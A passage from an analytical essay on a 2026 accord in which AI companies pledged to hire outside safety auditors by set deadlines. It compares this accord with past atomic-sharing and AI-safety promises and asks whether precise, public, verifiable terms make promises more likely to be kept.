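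The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's task force on AI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The commitment on directors is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date.

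None of these dates had passed by 6 December, so it was too early to assess compliance. Progress over the first two months consisted mainly of setting dates for promises that had been vague. The companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish, and the pledges are still voluntary. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face lawsuits from investors or customers, but one that openly missed the deadline would probably face only criticism.

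### What the kept promises had in common

The table leaves out the Baruch Plan, which never took effect.

| Promise | Were the terms specific? | Was it public? | Who could check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full atomic collaboration with Britain after the war (1944) | No | No | Only the two governments | Broken within two years |
| Atomic cooperation with Britain (1958) | Yes | Mostly | Congress and the British government | Still in force |
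| Reporting what models can do (2023) | Fairly | Yes | Anyone | Kept by all 16 companies |
| Protecting model weights (2023) | No | Yes, but not the security measures | Nobody outside | No public evidence from at least ten of 16 |
| Publishing a safety framework (2024) | Yes, with a date | Yes | Anyone | Twelve of 20 companies in 2025, some of them late |
| Hiring an outside auditor (2026) | Yes, with a date | Yes | Depends on what companies disclose | Due on 31 December 2026 |

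The promises with specific terms that outsiders could check were kept more often. This fits Wang and colleagues' recommendation that commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification. It also fits the atomic case, in which only the promise that Congress knew about survived, not the secret one.

However, part of the pattern comes from how researchers measure compliance. Promises that companies keep in public will score higher in a study that counts only public evidence. The table would look the same if every company had protected its weights perfectly and told nobody.

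Self-interest could explain much of the rest. Companies describe their models' abilities because this attracts customers, and the United States resumed atomic sharing with Britain when Britain had become a capable and useful ally against the Soviet Union. Companies may also agree to precise terms mainly when they already intend to meet them. In that case, precise terms would not make anyone more likely to keep a promise, but asking for them might still be useful, because a company's refusal would be a warning.

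There are also too few cases to rule out luck. Suppose a researcher has six promises, of which the parties kept two, and looks for a feature that only those two share. A feature that belongs to two of the six at random will match by chance once in 15 times. If the researcher considers ten such features, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

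There are good reasons to expect promises to be kept more often when they are precise, public and subject to outside checks. But the evidence for this is suggestive at best, and all of it comes from governments and companies that still had rivals.

The accord will soon provide a somewhat better test, because six companies have made the same promises with the same dates. Hiring an auditor is cheap and easy to verify. Delaying a valuable model because the auditor found a fault would be expensive, and outsiders might never hear of the fault. If the companies hire auditors but don't delay models when the auditors find faults, the precise terms will have secured only the cheaper part of the promise.
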